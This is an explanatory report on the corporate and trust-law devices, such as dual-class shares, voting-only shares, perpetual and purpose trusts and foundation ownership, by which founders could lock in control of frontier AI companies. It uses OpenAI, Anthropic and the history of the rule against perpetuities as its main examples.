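# Legal structures that could lock in control of advanced AI across generations

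## Who controls an AI company, and what it would mean to lock that control in

Company law and trust law give a founder, a family or a chosen group several ways to control a company for decades, or indefinitely, while owning little of it. Newspaper families and industrial dynasties used these methods long before AI existed, and companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, now use them too. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) lists Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, among the companies with more than one class of shares, which is the usual way to give insiders extra votes. It also describes a plan to do the same at Elon Musk's SpaceX. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust chooses most of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

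These arrangements are a concern for AI because they could lead to lock-in, where for a very long time nobody except those in power can change who holds power or what aims they set. Whether shares or a trust could cause lock-in depends first on how much a company vote can change an AI model.

### From a vote to a model

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise, and by default the candidates with the most votes win. Anyone with more than half the votes can normally fill every open seat.

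Whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually dismiss directors between elections, because the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* allows that majority to remove them with or without cause. A company can make this harder by splitting its board into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and a new majority holder may have to win two annual elections to get most of the seats. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's trust gets its power over the board through such a class of shares.

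Directors run the company or oversee the people who do. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among their tasks. Shareholders cannot manage the business themselves unless the statute or the charter specifically authorizes it. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which a majority stockholder tried to appoint a company's officers directly, and the court invalidated the appointments.

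To change what a model does, a controlling shareholder has to persuade or replace directors, who instruct or replace the chief executive, who directs the staff. This can take anywhere from an afternoon to a year, and is quickest when one person holds several of these roles. At SpaceX, for example, Musk is the chief executive, and the plan in the company's May 2026 filing gave him most of the shares that carry ten votes each.

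Four decisions about a frontier system matter here: whether to train it, whether to release it, who gets access and on what terms, and which values it learns to follow, such as what it refuses and whose instructions come first. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote on a few large steps, including mergers and the sale of nearly all the company's assets, but not on training or releasing a model. By default, all four decisions belong to the board, and boards leave most such decisions to executives.

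Companies also set their own rules for who can refuse to release a model. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough. A committee of the controlling nonprofit can still halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The rules at Anthropic are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the company's prospectus did not seem to explicitly require deferring to the board on such questions.

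Anthropic's safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, fills part of that gap. According to the policy's running log (Anthropic, 2023), the company can still pause development whenever it thinks fit, and since April 2026 the trust can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a stronger check, in which both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk the company adds to what already exists. The log also records a 2024 plan to vet partners for trustworthiness before adjusting a model's safeguards for them.

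These are company policies, though, and the company can rewrite them. Anthropic issued eight versions of this one between September 2023 and May 2026. Nothing suggests that it did so in bad faith, since the technology was changing quickly, but a safety policy lasts only as long as the people who can amend it choose to keep it. Who chooses a model's values is even harder to trace through corporate documents. Shareholders don't vote on them, and without a special rule, the decision falls to whichever executives and researchers the board has left in charge.

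### Votes without ownership

A share combines voting rights with economic rights, which are claims on dividends and on the company's value. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* lets a company separate the two by issuing classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers.

The Supreme Court of Delaware held in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966) that a company can issue a share that carries a vote and almost nothing else. Two families had equal votes in Giant Food, a grocery company, and each elected two directors. To prevent deadlock, they created a single extra share in 1949 that elected a fifth director. It paid no dividends and had no claim on the company's assets beyond its face value of $10. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, held the share and voted himself onto the board. In 1964 the board made him president by three votes to two, and the head of the losing family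 sued, arguing that the share was illegal because it had almost no rights besides its vote. The court upheld the share, reading the statute to permit stock with only voting rights as well as stock with only property rights.

Six decades later, Anthropic's founders use the same freedom on a larger scale. They hold 50.1% of the general vote through one share with no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

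In a less extreme split, a founder's shares might carry *k* votes each and everyone else's one. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of all shares then has a majority of the votes when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per founder share, the threshold is one eleventh, or about 9.1% of the company. If half of all shares belong to a third class with no votes, the threshold drops to about 4.5%. The company can keep selling non-voting shares without reducing the founder's share of the votes, which is why the Delaware Court of Chancery observed in *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023) that insiders with such a class available can keep control whatever their economic stake.

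### The devices

High-vote shares carry more votes than the ordinary shares sold to the public, and companies that have them are known as dual-class. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Two kinds of charter clause largely decide how long the extra votes last. A sunset ends them after a set time or event, such as the founder's death. A permitted transfer lets the shares keep their extra votes when they pass to someone else, often a family trust.

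A trust begins when one person (the settlor) transfers property to another (the trustee), who legally owns it but must manage it for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). If the property is shares, the trustee normally votes them.

For centuries the rule against perpetuities limited how long a settlor could tie up property in a trust. It voids a future interest in property unless that interest must vest or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was created. Many places have repealed or loosened the rule, and a perpetual trust can last forever or for many centuries. A dynasty trust serves successive generations of a family. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term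 Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics with the power, over time, to elect most of the board. In a directed trust, someone other than the trustee decides particular matters, which can include how to vote the trust's shares.

A foundation is a nonprofit with a stated purpose and its own board, which often picks its own successors. It owns property in its own name and has no shareholders, so nobody can buy or inherit it. Foundation ownership means that a foundation controls a business, though it need not hold most of the economic rights. For example, Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake in the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

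### Three tests of lock-in

Whether any of this amounts to lock-in depends on how long the control can last, who outside the controlling group can remove or overrule that group, and how much power over the technology control of the company gives.

Control can last for much more or less time than its legal term. A share with no expiry date stops giving its holder control when the holder sells it or the company fails. A person's control ends at death unless the charter or a trust continues it, while a body that chooses its own new members can keep control after the original members leave. Trustees of Anthropic's trust, for example, serve one-year terms but elect their successors.

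Outsiders who might overrule a controlling group include other shareholders, courts and governments. Minority shareholders don't have enough votes. Courts defer to directors who act with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even when their decision proves unwise, so a lawsuit is a better remedy for self-dealing than for recklessness. Stock exchanges exempt controlled companies, in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors, from some of their rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Governments can still legislate, and they can sometimes bargain with a company. For example, the foundation's authority over OpenAI's board is part of a memorandum with California's attorney general.

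Employees and investors can also check a board's power informally. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, as it was entitled to do. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out. Neither group could outvote the board, but together they had reversed its decision. The episode suggests that a group's formal authority can overstate or understate its actual power.

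Reach is the hardest of the three to judge. Whoever controls the votes chooses who runs the company, and the company decides what to build, but it needs staff, chips, customers and a government that tolerates it. Controlling a laboratory with several close rivals gives much less reach than controlling one with a long lead. A right to halt a release is also narrower than a right to order one or to choose the model's values.

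### Two opposed worries

Critics of entrenched control fear founders, and later heirs, who answer to nobody. The Council of Institutional Investors, which has long campaigned against dual-class shares, warns that a founder-knows-best approach can entrench managers and keep them from seeing that their strategy needs to change. Heirs make the problem worse because nobody chose them for their judgment. With AI, the complaint extends beyond shareholders. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions about a dangerous technology without political accountability, and points out that nobody elected Altman to make them.

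The opposite fear is that investors will push a company into risks that a protected board would refuse. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that directors are under pressure to serve shareholders' financial interests because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Unlike customers and suppliers, the public cannot bargain for better terms, yet it would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In its view, that form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but gives them little incentive to do so. The paper argues that a trust with no financial stake in the company would provide that incentive, and could keep executives from putting speed to market ahead of careful checks for catastrophic risk.

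Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, agrees that the pressure is real and concludes that the leading AI companies all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. If that is right, the protective structures built so far have been too weak to prevent it.

Both camps tend to overlook that taking votes from a founder gives them to investors and still leaves the public with none. Protection from investors doesn't make anyone careful, either. A board that nobody can dismiss can refuse a dangerous release, but it can also insist on one over the objections of frightened shareholders. The case for insulation therefore depends on who holds the protected seats, what duties they have and who can enforce those duties. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees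 "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### What the evidence can show

Statutes and court rulings establish what the law allows. *Lehrman v. Cohen* shows that a Delaware company may issue a share that carries a vote but no real financial stake. It doesn't show how many companies would want one. Charters and securities filings record what founders actually chose. They are reliable on share classes but contain almost nothing about how companies behave. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when so little has to be public.

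Statistics on large numbers of trusts and companies show what usually happened to them. But much of the work on dual-class firms measures shareholder returns, which are poor evidence of who held power or whether a dangerous product went ahead. Individual cases show how control lasted or failed, often in useful detail, but the famous ones drew attention because something unusual happened.

None of this evidence comes from a company whose main product could do the work of its own staff. We therefore have to rely on theory to judge whether AI would remove the frictions that have ended corporate control in the past, and there is very little history to test that theory against.

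## Statutes and cases: the rule against perpetuities and its abolition

For about three centuries, the rule against perpetuities stopped founders from using private trusts to keep control indefinitely. But the rule still allowed a good deal, which limits how much its repeal changes.

### What the rule forbids

The standard wording of the rule against perpetuities comes from John Chipman Gray, whose treatise first appeared in 1886: "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all ...". The "life in being" must be that of someone already alive when the settlor creates the interest. An interest vests once its owner is known and the owner's right to the property no longer depends on any condition, even if the owner has to wait to receive it.

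*Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), the Ministry of Justice's official notes on the English statute of that name, illustrates the rule with two gifts in a will. A gift to the first of A's children to reach 21 is valid, because any child of A who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of A's death. A gift to the first of A's children to become a doctor fails if none is a doctor yet, because a child might qualify after that period. The original rule voided a gift that could vest too late, however unlikely that was. Dukeminier and Krier, in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, recall that courts voided gifts on the assumption that a woman of 70 might have another child.

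The rule applied regardless of what the owner had wanted. In *17 Del. Ch. 203* (1930), the Delaware Court of Chancery called it "a peremptory command of law" whose object is to defeat intention. Henry McComb's will had given his daughter a power to decide who would take the trust property after her. Everything in the will complied with the rule, but the daughter used her power to benefit her unborn grandchildren, whose interests fell outside the limit.

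Suppose a founder signs an irrevocable trust in 2026 and names a newborn as the measuring life. The property goes outright to whichever of the founder's descendants are alive 21 years after that child's death. If the child dies at 90, in 2116, the descendants take the property in 2137, 111 years after the trust began. The gift is valid from the start because, however long the child lives, the owners will be known 21 years after the death of someone who was alive in 2026.

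The child need not be a relative. English lawyers used to name all the living descendants of Queen Victoria because at least one was likely to live to be very old. Dukeminier and Krier report that England's Law Commission later proposed a fixed period of 125 years because that was probably the longest a drafter could get this way. They compare the method to naming a dozen healthy babies. If the last survivor died at 104, the further 21 years the rule allows would bring the total to exactly 125.

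Even the strict rule let a well-advised founder tie up assets for about a century. If the worry is that a small group will control AI during the decades when it transforms the economy, repeal adds little, because a century is already long enough. Repeal matters more if the worry is that a founder's aims will persist for many generations.

Dukeminier and Krier explain why judges tied the rule to living people. A father could assess the relatives he knew, so the courts let his judgment bind them, and later extended the period to cover the childhood of the next generation. He could know nothing about people not yet born. Likewise, a founder who picks trustees today and tries to set rules for their successors can know nothing about whoever holds those seats in 2137.

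### What the rule leaves alone

The rule limits how late an interest can vest. It restrains how long a trust can last only indirectly, as Hirsch and Wang (1992) note in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*. For instance, if a right to income for life vested in a one-year-old in 2137, the trust could run into the 2220s, provided that the person or charity next in line was also fixed by 2137. Lawyers still speak of a trust "lasting for the perpetuity period", mostly because trusts tend to wind up once the last life interest ends.

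Separate rules govern the accumulation of income. A settlor can tell trustees to add income to the fund instead of paying it out, and over time the fund can become enormous. Peter Thellusson, a wealthy London merchant, left a will that did this for so long that none of his descendants alive at his death could benefit. The courts upheld it in *Thellusson v. Woodford* in 1799 and again on appeal in 1805. According to the Ministry of Justice, people feared that such hoards could compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown, so Parliament restricted accumulation. This fear that private wealth would outgrow the state resembles the modern fear about AI companies. England has since lifted the restriction for all but charitable trusts, and the Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* lets trustees accumulate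 income without limit.

Another set of rules guards against property that nobody can sell. South Dakota Codified Laws' *Absolute power of alienation* (2026) bars any condition that suspends the power to transfer property for longer than lives in being plus 30 years. A trust satisfies this requirement if the trustee can sell the trust's assets. A South Dakota trust can therefore keep a company's shares forever, but a founder who forbade every future trustee to sell them could violate the rule. Delaware's code seems more permissive. It protects interests in personal property, which includes shares, from being void under the rule against perpetuities "or otherwise", which seems broad enough to cover restraints on sale as well.

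Purpose trusts have had their own time limit because they have no beneficiaries whose interests could vest. The UK's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* expressly keeps that limit for non-charitable purpose trusts, and English courts accept few such trusts anyway. Delaware has abolished the limit, a little-noticed change that matters more for a purpose trust like Anthropic's than the repeal of Gray's rule.

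Companies and charities never faced these limits in the same way. A company owns its property outright, so nothing is waiting to vest, and its existence has no natural end. Dobris points out in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* that Americans in the early nineteenth century distrusted business corporations so much that many corporations needed special legislation to exist, but hardly anyone now objects that they are perpetual. Charities have been exempt for centuries because of the good they do. A gift that might pass from a private owner to a charity in the distant future still has to satisfy the rule in England, but a charity that already owns the property can keep it or later pass it to another charity.

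The OpenAI Foundation therefore doesn't need the rule to be repealed, and neither does an ordinary holding company. Repeal matters mainly for private trusts and purpose trusts. Shares are particularly well suited to these trusts because the company can also last forever. In 2000, Dobris suggested that the "ultimate" perpetuity might be a perpetual trust that owns a perpetual corporation, which exploits very long-lived intellectual property.

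### How the rule fell away

Landowners tried to keep estates in the family long before anyone formulated the rule. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* starts the history in 1285, when an English statute made it possible to leave land to an heir, then to that heir's heir, and so on without end. Judges later let the current holder escape these terms by deliberately losing a sham lawsuit. Courts kept finding ways to free the land as lawyers invented new ways to tie it up.

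The modern rule against perpetuities began with the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* in 1682. Lord Nottingham upheld a family settlement because its uncertainty would end within the lifetime of someone already living. Courts then took about 150 years to settle on allowing a further 21 years after that lifetime.

American reformers began to soften the rule in the mid-twentieth century. In 1947 Pennsylvania's legislature decided that courts should wait and see whether an interest actually vested too late, instead of voiding it because it might. In the 1980s a national body that drafts model state laws added a simpler alternative, under which an interest would also be valid if it vested within 90 years. Dukeminier and Krier think this did more damage than its drafters intended. They object that 90 is "a number and not a principle", and once the limit was just a number, legislators could easily pick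 a larger one.

South Dakota had already gone further with a one-sentence provision from 1983, which states that the common-law rule does not apply in the state (South Dakota Codified Laws, *Rule against perpetuities not in force*, 2026). Simmons (2024) contends in *R.I.P. RAP* that South Dakota had never recognized the rule, and that almost nobody noticed the 1983 law when it passed. Idaho and Wisconsin also allowed perpetual trusts, but people rarely made them there either.

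Then federal tax law changed. Since 1916 the United States has taxed property that passes at death, but a person who has only a right to income for life has nothing to pass on. Wealthy families exploited this by giving each generation an income for life from a trust. The founder's estate paid tax once, and the next payment might not fall due for a century. In 1986 Congress closed this loophole with the generation-skipping transfer tax, which applies when a trust's property moves down a generation without being taxed in the estate of the generation above.

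The same law gave each person an exemption, initially $1 million, with no time limit. Property placed in a trust under the exemption, and all its later growth, stays free of the tax for as long as state law allows the trust to continue. According to Cronan, the exemption was $12.92 million in 2023 and the tax rate was 40%. Congress set the exemption at $15 million for 2026.

The length of the trust suddenly mattered because a longer trust could avoid more rounds of tax. Suppose a trust holds $1 million that grows at 5% a year for 90 years, and it pays nothing out. The money becomes about $81 million. If a 40% tax falls due every 30 years, only about $17 million is left. A startup founder can shelter much more by giving the trust shares while they are nearly worthless, since the exemption has to cover only their value on the day of the gift. The tax also affects control, because heirs who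 owe a large bill often have to sell shares and usually lose the votes attached to them.

States that allowed perpetual trusts could now attract trust business from people who lived elsewhere. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 5, Title 25, Delaware Code* (1995) removed the limit for personal property and kept one for land. Dukeminier and Krier quote its preamble, which gives competition with South Dakota and Wisconsin as the reason. New Jersey followed so that its banks could offer perpetual trusts too, and Connecticut lawyers complained of losing clients. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, found that abolishing the rule brought a state no extra trust business before the 1986 tax, but a substantial amount afterwards.

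By 2003 at least 17 more states had permitted perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. The timing doesn't support the idea that legislatures were responding to wealthy families' demand for dynasties, because those families could have used South Dakota trusts before 1986 and mostly didn't. Dukeminier and Krier also leave open a more charitable explanation, that the rule had been out of date for years and the 1986 generation-skipping transfer tax gave people a reason to abolish it.

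### Where the limits now stand

Some legislatures abolished the rule, while others set a very long time limit. Florida first replaced its 90-year limit with 360 years. Adam Hirsch, a Florida law professor, told Dukeminier that the figure was arbitrary, and that there had been talk of a thousand-year limit and "Millennial Trusts". Florida later adopted a thousand-year limit for trusts made since July 2022, according to Florida Statutes' *Statutory rule against perpetuities* (2023). Nevada Revised Statutes' *Statutory rule against perpetuities* uses 365 years. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 29, House of Representatives* (2019) allows 1,000 years, and Minnesota recently went from 90 years to 500, according to the law firm Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*. Texas set its limit at 300 years in 2021, according to Bright Haws and McMillan's *A New Texas Rule Against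 Perpetuities for Trusts* (2021).

California and New York, where many wealthy founders live, have been slower to change. California still has the uniform rule (Micheli 2026, *Uniform Rule Against Perpetuities*), and New York's statute (N.Y. Estates, Powers & Trusts Law, *Rule against perpetuities*) follows Gray almost word for word. Outside the United States, several financial centres have abolished the rule, and others have chosen fixed periods of around a century.

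| Place | Longest period for a private trust that holds shares | Statute or date of reform |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | No limit, if someone can sell the property | South Dakota Codified Laws |
| Delaware | No limit; 110 years for land held directly | Delaware Code |
| Ireland | No limit | 2009 |
| Jersey | No limit | 2006 |
| Guernsey | No limit | 2007 |
| Bermuda | No limit, except for land in Bermuda | 2009 |
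| Cayman Islands | No limit for "STAR" trusts, which can serve people or purposes | 1997 |
| Hong Kong | No limit | 2013 |
| Manitoba | No limit | 1983 |
| Saskatchewan | No limit | 2009 |
| South Australia | No limit | 1996 |
| Wyoming | 1,000 years | Wyoming Legislature |
| Florida | 1,000 years | Florida Statutes |
| Minnesota | 500 years | Gislason & Hunter |
| Nevada | 365 years | Nevada Revised Statutes |
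| Texas | 300 years | 2021 |
| England and Wales | 125 years | UK Parliament |
| New Zealand | 125 years, as a limit on the trust's whole life | 2019 |
| Singapore | 100 years | 2004 |
| California | 90 years, or lives in being plus 21 years | Micheli |
| New South Wales | 80 years | 1984 |
| New York | Lives in being plus 21 years | N.Y. Estates, Powers & Trusts Law |

Most of these periods apply only to trusts made after the reform, and legislatures that compete for trust business amend their laws often. For control of a company, a 1,000-year limit is probably little different in practice from no limit, because few companies have survived even 100 years.

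### Choosing a law from elsewhere

A Californian founder can use South Dakota's trust law without moving there. Dukeminier and Krier describe how one South Dakota trust company served clients from outside the state. The client's own lawyers could draft the trust, and the client's own managers could invest the money from another state. The local company administered the trust, kept its records in South Dakota and executed its trades there, which gave the trust enough of a connection to the state for its law to apply. Wyoming's statute explicitly requires a connection for its thousand-year period: Wyoming law must govern the trust, and the trustee must keep a place of business in the state.

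American courts generally respect a settlor's choice of law for movable property, such as shares, if the chosen state has a real connection with the trust. They can refuse if the choice would offend a strong public policy of the state with the closest ties to the trust. For land, the law of the place where it lies normally governs. Under the Delaware Code, though, an interest in a company does not count as land even if the company owns land. A trust would therefore face Delaware's 110-year limit if it held a data centre directly, but not if it held shares in the company that owned the data centre.

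The Hague Trusts Convention of 1985 applies a similar approach between countries. The law the settlor chooses governs the trust, including any limit on how long it can last, and member countries recognize the trust even if their own law has nothing like it. But a country can still apply its own mandatory rules, such as those that reserve part of an estate for children, and can refuse a result that plainly conflicts with its public policy. It can also decline to recognize a trust whose only significant links with countries that have trusts are the chosen law, the place of administration and the trustee's home. The convention does not settle whether the settlor validly transferred the shares to the trustee. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so American courts rely on their own rules.

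Whichever trust law a founder chooses, the company's charter and the law of the state where it is incorporated still determine how many votes each share carries and whether the trustee keeps those votes. A founder may therefore need a Delaware company, a South Dakota trustee and a charter clause that permits the transfer of shares to the trust. A defect in any of these could end the trust's control of the company early.

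### Whether perpetual trusts are a good idea

Critics object mainly to how perpetual trusts benefit rich families. The ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says* summarizes an essay by the law professor Ray Madoff, who argues that any wealthy American can now provide for heirs forever by hiring a trustee in the right state. An ordinary trust shrinks as it pays out money, but a dynasty trust can instead buy houses, aircraft or whole businesses and let the family use them, which keeps the assets away from tax collectors and creditors.

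Dukeminier and Krier are more concerned with how such trusts will work in practice. Circumstances change in ways the settlor could not foresee, and one generation dictates terms to all later ones. Beneficiaries also multiply. If every descendant has two children, the founder has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, and a trust whose trustees owe duties to all of them will be hard to run. Families have often lost control of companies this way. A purpose trust avoids this problem, so it may be more durable even though it lacks a family's loyalty.

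Fein, in *A Defense of Perpetual Trusts* (ACTEC Law Journal, 2022), replies that the debate has looked at only one kind of perpetual trust, the dynasty trust. Fein concedes that dynasty trusts exploit a tax loophole and calls them unsavory. But private foundations and stewardship trusts, which hold a business for the sake of its mission, also need perpetuity, and each kind used to need a special exemption from a legislature. General repeal of the rule lets people create new kinds of socially useful trusts without seeking an exemption.

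Fein's defence fits Anthropic's trust better than Madoff's criticism does, because no family stands to inherit the trust and its stated purpose is public. But the repeal statutes contain no test of purpose. Delaware's code allows the same unlimited life to a trust that protects the public from a dangerous model and to one that keeps a founder's descendants in control of that model. Hirsch and Wang saw a related weakness in the old rule, which set a single time limit on control over how people use property, how trustees invest it and who receives it. They suggested that the law treat these kinds of control separately. Under that approach, a legislature could let a family's money stay in trust for centuries and still set a much shorter limit on voting control of a company.

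### The constitutional challenge

Some state constitutions forbid perpetuities. North Carolina's 1776 declaration of rights condemned "perpetuities and monopolies" as "contrary to the genius of a free state". In *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014) count nine states with such a ban, five of which nevertheless have statutes that allow perpetual trusts. They argue that the framers of these clauses wanted to abolish the inherited estates that English families had tied up for generations. A perpetual trust ties up property in the same way, so on their reading those five statutes are invalid.

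Raatz, by contrast, argues in *State Constitution Perpetuities Provisions* that the early constitutions used "perpetuity" to mean property that nobody had the power to sell, which excludes a trust whose trustee can sell its property. In 1820 North Carolina's highest court upheld a perpetual charitable trust on this ground. Gray himself thought the constitutional clauses had no bearing on late vesting and dismissed them as "pieces of declamation".

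Courts and officials have also disagreed about whether such laws are constitutional. A North Carolina appeals court upheld that state's repeal in 2010. Ezel's *Arizona's rule against perpetuities* summarizes a 2018 opinion in which Arizona's attorney general concluded that the state's 500-year period and its exception for perpetual trusts were both probably unconstitutional. The University of Wyoming Extension reports that Wyoming's supreme court has read the state's ban on perpetuities as embodying the common-law rule, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that allows 1,000 years. Nevada's voters refused to remove their ban in 2002, and the legislature later adopted a 365-year period.

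Raatz's list of the nine states also includes Texas, Arkansas, Montana, Oklahoma and Tennessee. It does not include South Dakota or Delaware, so the challenge does not apply in the two states that matter most here. It could still affect a founder who lives in Texas and uses a trust elsewhere, because Horowitz and Sitkoff conclude that courts in states with a ban may not recognize perpetual trusts at all. But a Texas court would first need authority over a trustee in South Dakota, and few people would have both a reason and the legal standing to bring the case.

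### Restoring a limit

Cronan would have the states fix this, through a model statute that revives a reasonable time limit and through courts that are readier to modify or end old trusts. But states attract trust business by being lenient, so a state that restored the limit alone would mainly drive its trust companies' clients to other states.

Congress does not have that problem, and its tax exemption started the race, so several proposals would change federal tax law. Lawrence Waggoner, who led the drafting of the 90-year model law, blamed Congress in the title of his paper *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (Waggoner, 2014). The Obama administration repeatedly proposed ending the exemption 90 years after a trust began, and a 2021 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would have cut the period to 50 years. Neither became law.

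A tax cap would probably limit corporate control less than inherited wealth. It would make a long trust more expensive without ending it. A founder with billions of dollars in shares has already far exceeded the exemption, and presumably has other reasons for wanting a trust. The cap would have the least effect on shares without economic rights, such as the Anthropic founders' single share. Such a share may have a low taxable value because it can never pay anything, although a tax authority could argue that control is worth a great deal.

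Any new limit might also come too late for existing trusts. The 1986 tax did not apply to trusts made before it, England's 2009 Act left most older trusts under their old periods, and Florida's 360-year trusts kept that limit when the legislature raised it to 1,000 years. Legislatures usually avoid rewriting arrangements that were lawful when people made them. If one restored a limit in 2035 and followed that practice, the trusts that AI founders are setting up now would keep their original duration.

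## Trust law: holding a company's votes in a perpetual trust

The repeal of the rule against perpetuities lets a trust last forever, but to lock in control of a company, the founder must also decide who votes the trust's shares, who replaces those people and who can change the trust's terms. Federal tax law limits these choices by penalizing founders who give shares away but keep voting them.

### Setting up the trust

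Suppose a founder in California owns high-vote shares in a young AI company and wants her descendants, or people they trust, to control it long after her death. She first picks a state that allows perpetual trusts, such as South Dakota or Delaware. State income tax is one reason to look beyond California. Delaware does not tax income that a trust accumulates for beneficiaries who live elsewhere. Northern Trust, a bank that sells such trusts, calculates in its guide *Advantages of Delaware Trusts* (2026) that this could save $1.33 million on a $10 million gain. California might tax the trust anyway if one of its trustees or investment advisers lives there, so she could lose the saving if she chooses old colleagues in San Francisco to vote the shares.

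She then transfers the shares while they are cheap enough for her tax exemption to cover them. If they are worth too much, she can sell them to the trust instead. She gives the trust some cash as security, and it pays for the shares with a promissory note at the lowest interest rate the tax authorities accept. Say the note is for $10 million at 4%, with principal and interest due after nine years, and the shares rise to $100 million. The trust then owes her about $14 million, and the other $86 million has left her estate without using up her exemption. But the trust may have to sell some shares to pay her and lose their votes.

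Trustees have a general duty to spread risk, so a professional trustee would normally be reluctant to keep a whole fund in one company. Members of the DuPont family addressed this in the early 1900s by instructing trustees to hold on to DuPont stock. In 1986 Delaware became the first state to recognize these arrangements, called directed trusts, by statute, and more than 40 states now have some version of the law.

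Under the Delaware Code's *Chapter 33. Administrative Provisions*, the founder can name an adviser who tells the trustee how to vote. A trustee who obeys is liable only for wilful misconduct (intentional wrongdoing, not recklessness). The trustee need not monitor the adviser or warn the beneficiaries about a bad decision. Unless the trust document says otherwise, the adviser is a fiduciary, who must act for the beneficiaries and not for personal advantage. A bank could therefore legally own most of a company's votes while someone with no fiduciary duty decides how to cast them. However, Northern Trust reports that most advisers do serve as fiduciaries.

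A wealthy family can instead set up a private trust company, which acts as trustee only for that family's trusts. It cannot die or retire, and its directors can vote the AI company's shares as a committee. But whoever appoints those directors indirectly controls the AI company, so the founder has to decide who will own the trust company after her. Some families put the trust company's shares in a purpose trust.

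The founder can also appoint a protector with power to remove and replace the trustees, the advisers and other protectors. This power lets the protector influence how others vote the trust's shares without voting any directly. The protector can also have power to amend the trust document for tax reasons or to make the trust easier to run.

The document must also specify how to fill each seat. A member might name a successor, the remaining members might elect one, or each branch of the family might choose its own. If the procedure fails, a court can usually intervene. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes an amendment that extends Delaware's rules on resignation and replacement to people whose role is to appoint or remove others. This should help trusts refill those positions without a court order. The founder can explain her intentions in a letter of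 wishes, but the letter is not part of the governing document.

In 41 states, a trustee with discretion to pay out a trust's capital can replace terms that stop working by decanting, which means moving the capital into a second trust with different terms. Delaware's version lets the trustee drop beneficiaries but not add them, and requires no notice to anyone. A trustee can use it to move the trust to another state or to add advisers and protectors. In 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery held a decanting void because the original trust did not allow the trustee to pay out capital. A trustee in 2090 might also use decanting to give the votes to someone the founder would never have chosen.

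### The tax on votes a founder keeps

Trust law allows the founder to name herself as the adviser who votes the shares. Northern Trust suggests this to clients who dislike having a trustee manage their private business. But Greenleaf Trust's *The IRC 2036b Trap* (2026) warns that if the founder can still vote the shares she gave away, the government may tax them at her death as if she still owned them.

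Founders could once put company shares in a trust and keep voting them without having the shares counted in their taxable estates. In 1948 Charles Gilman put six shares of the Gilman Paper Company into a trust for his children. According to the appeals court's opinion, published by Justia, those shares carried 60% of the votes, and Gilman voted them as one of three trustees while he ran the company. The Tax Court held that he had not kept the "enjoyment" of the shares, so they stayed out of his taxable estate. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view of retained votes in *United States v. Byrum* (1972). Congress's response culminated in section 2036(b) of the tax code (Davidowitz and Byer, 2016).

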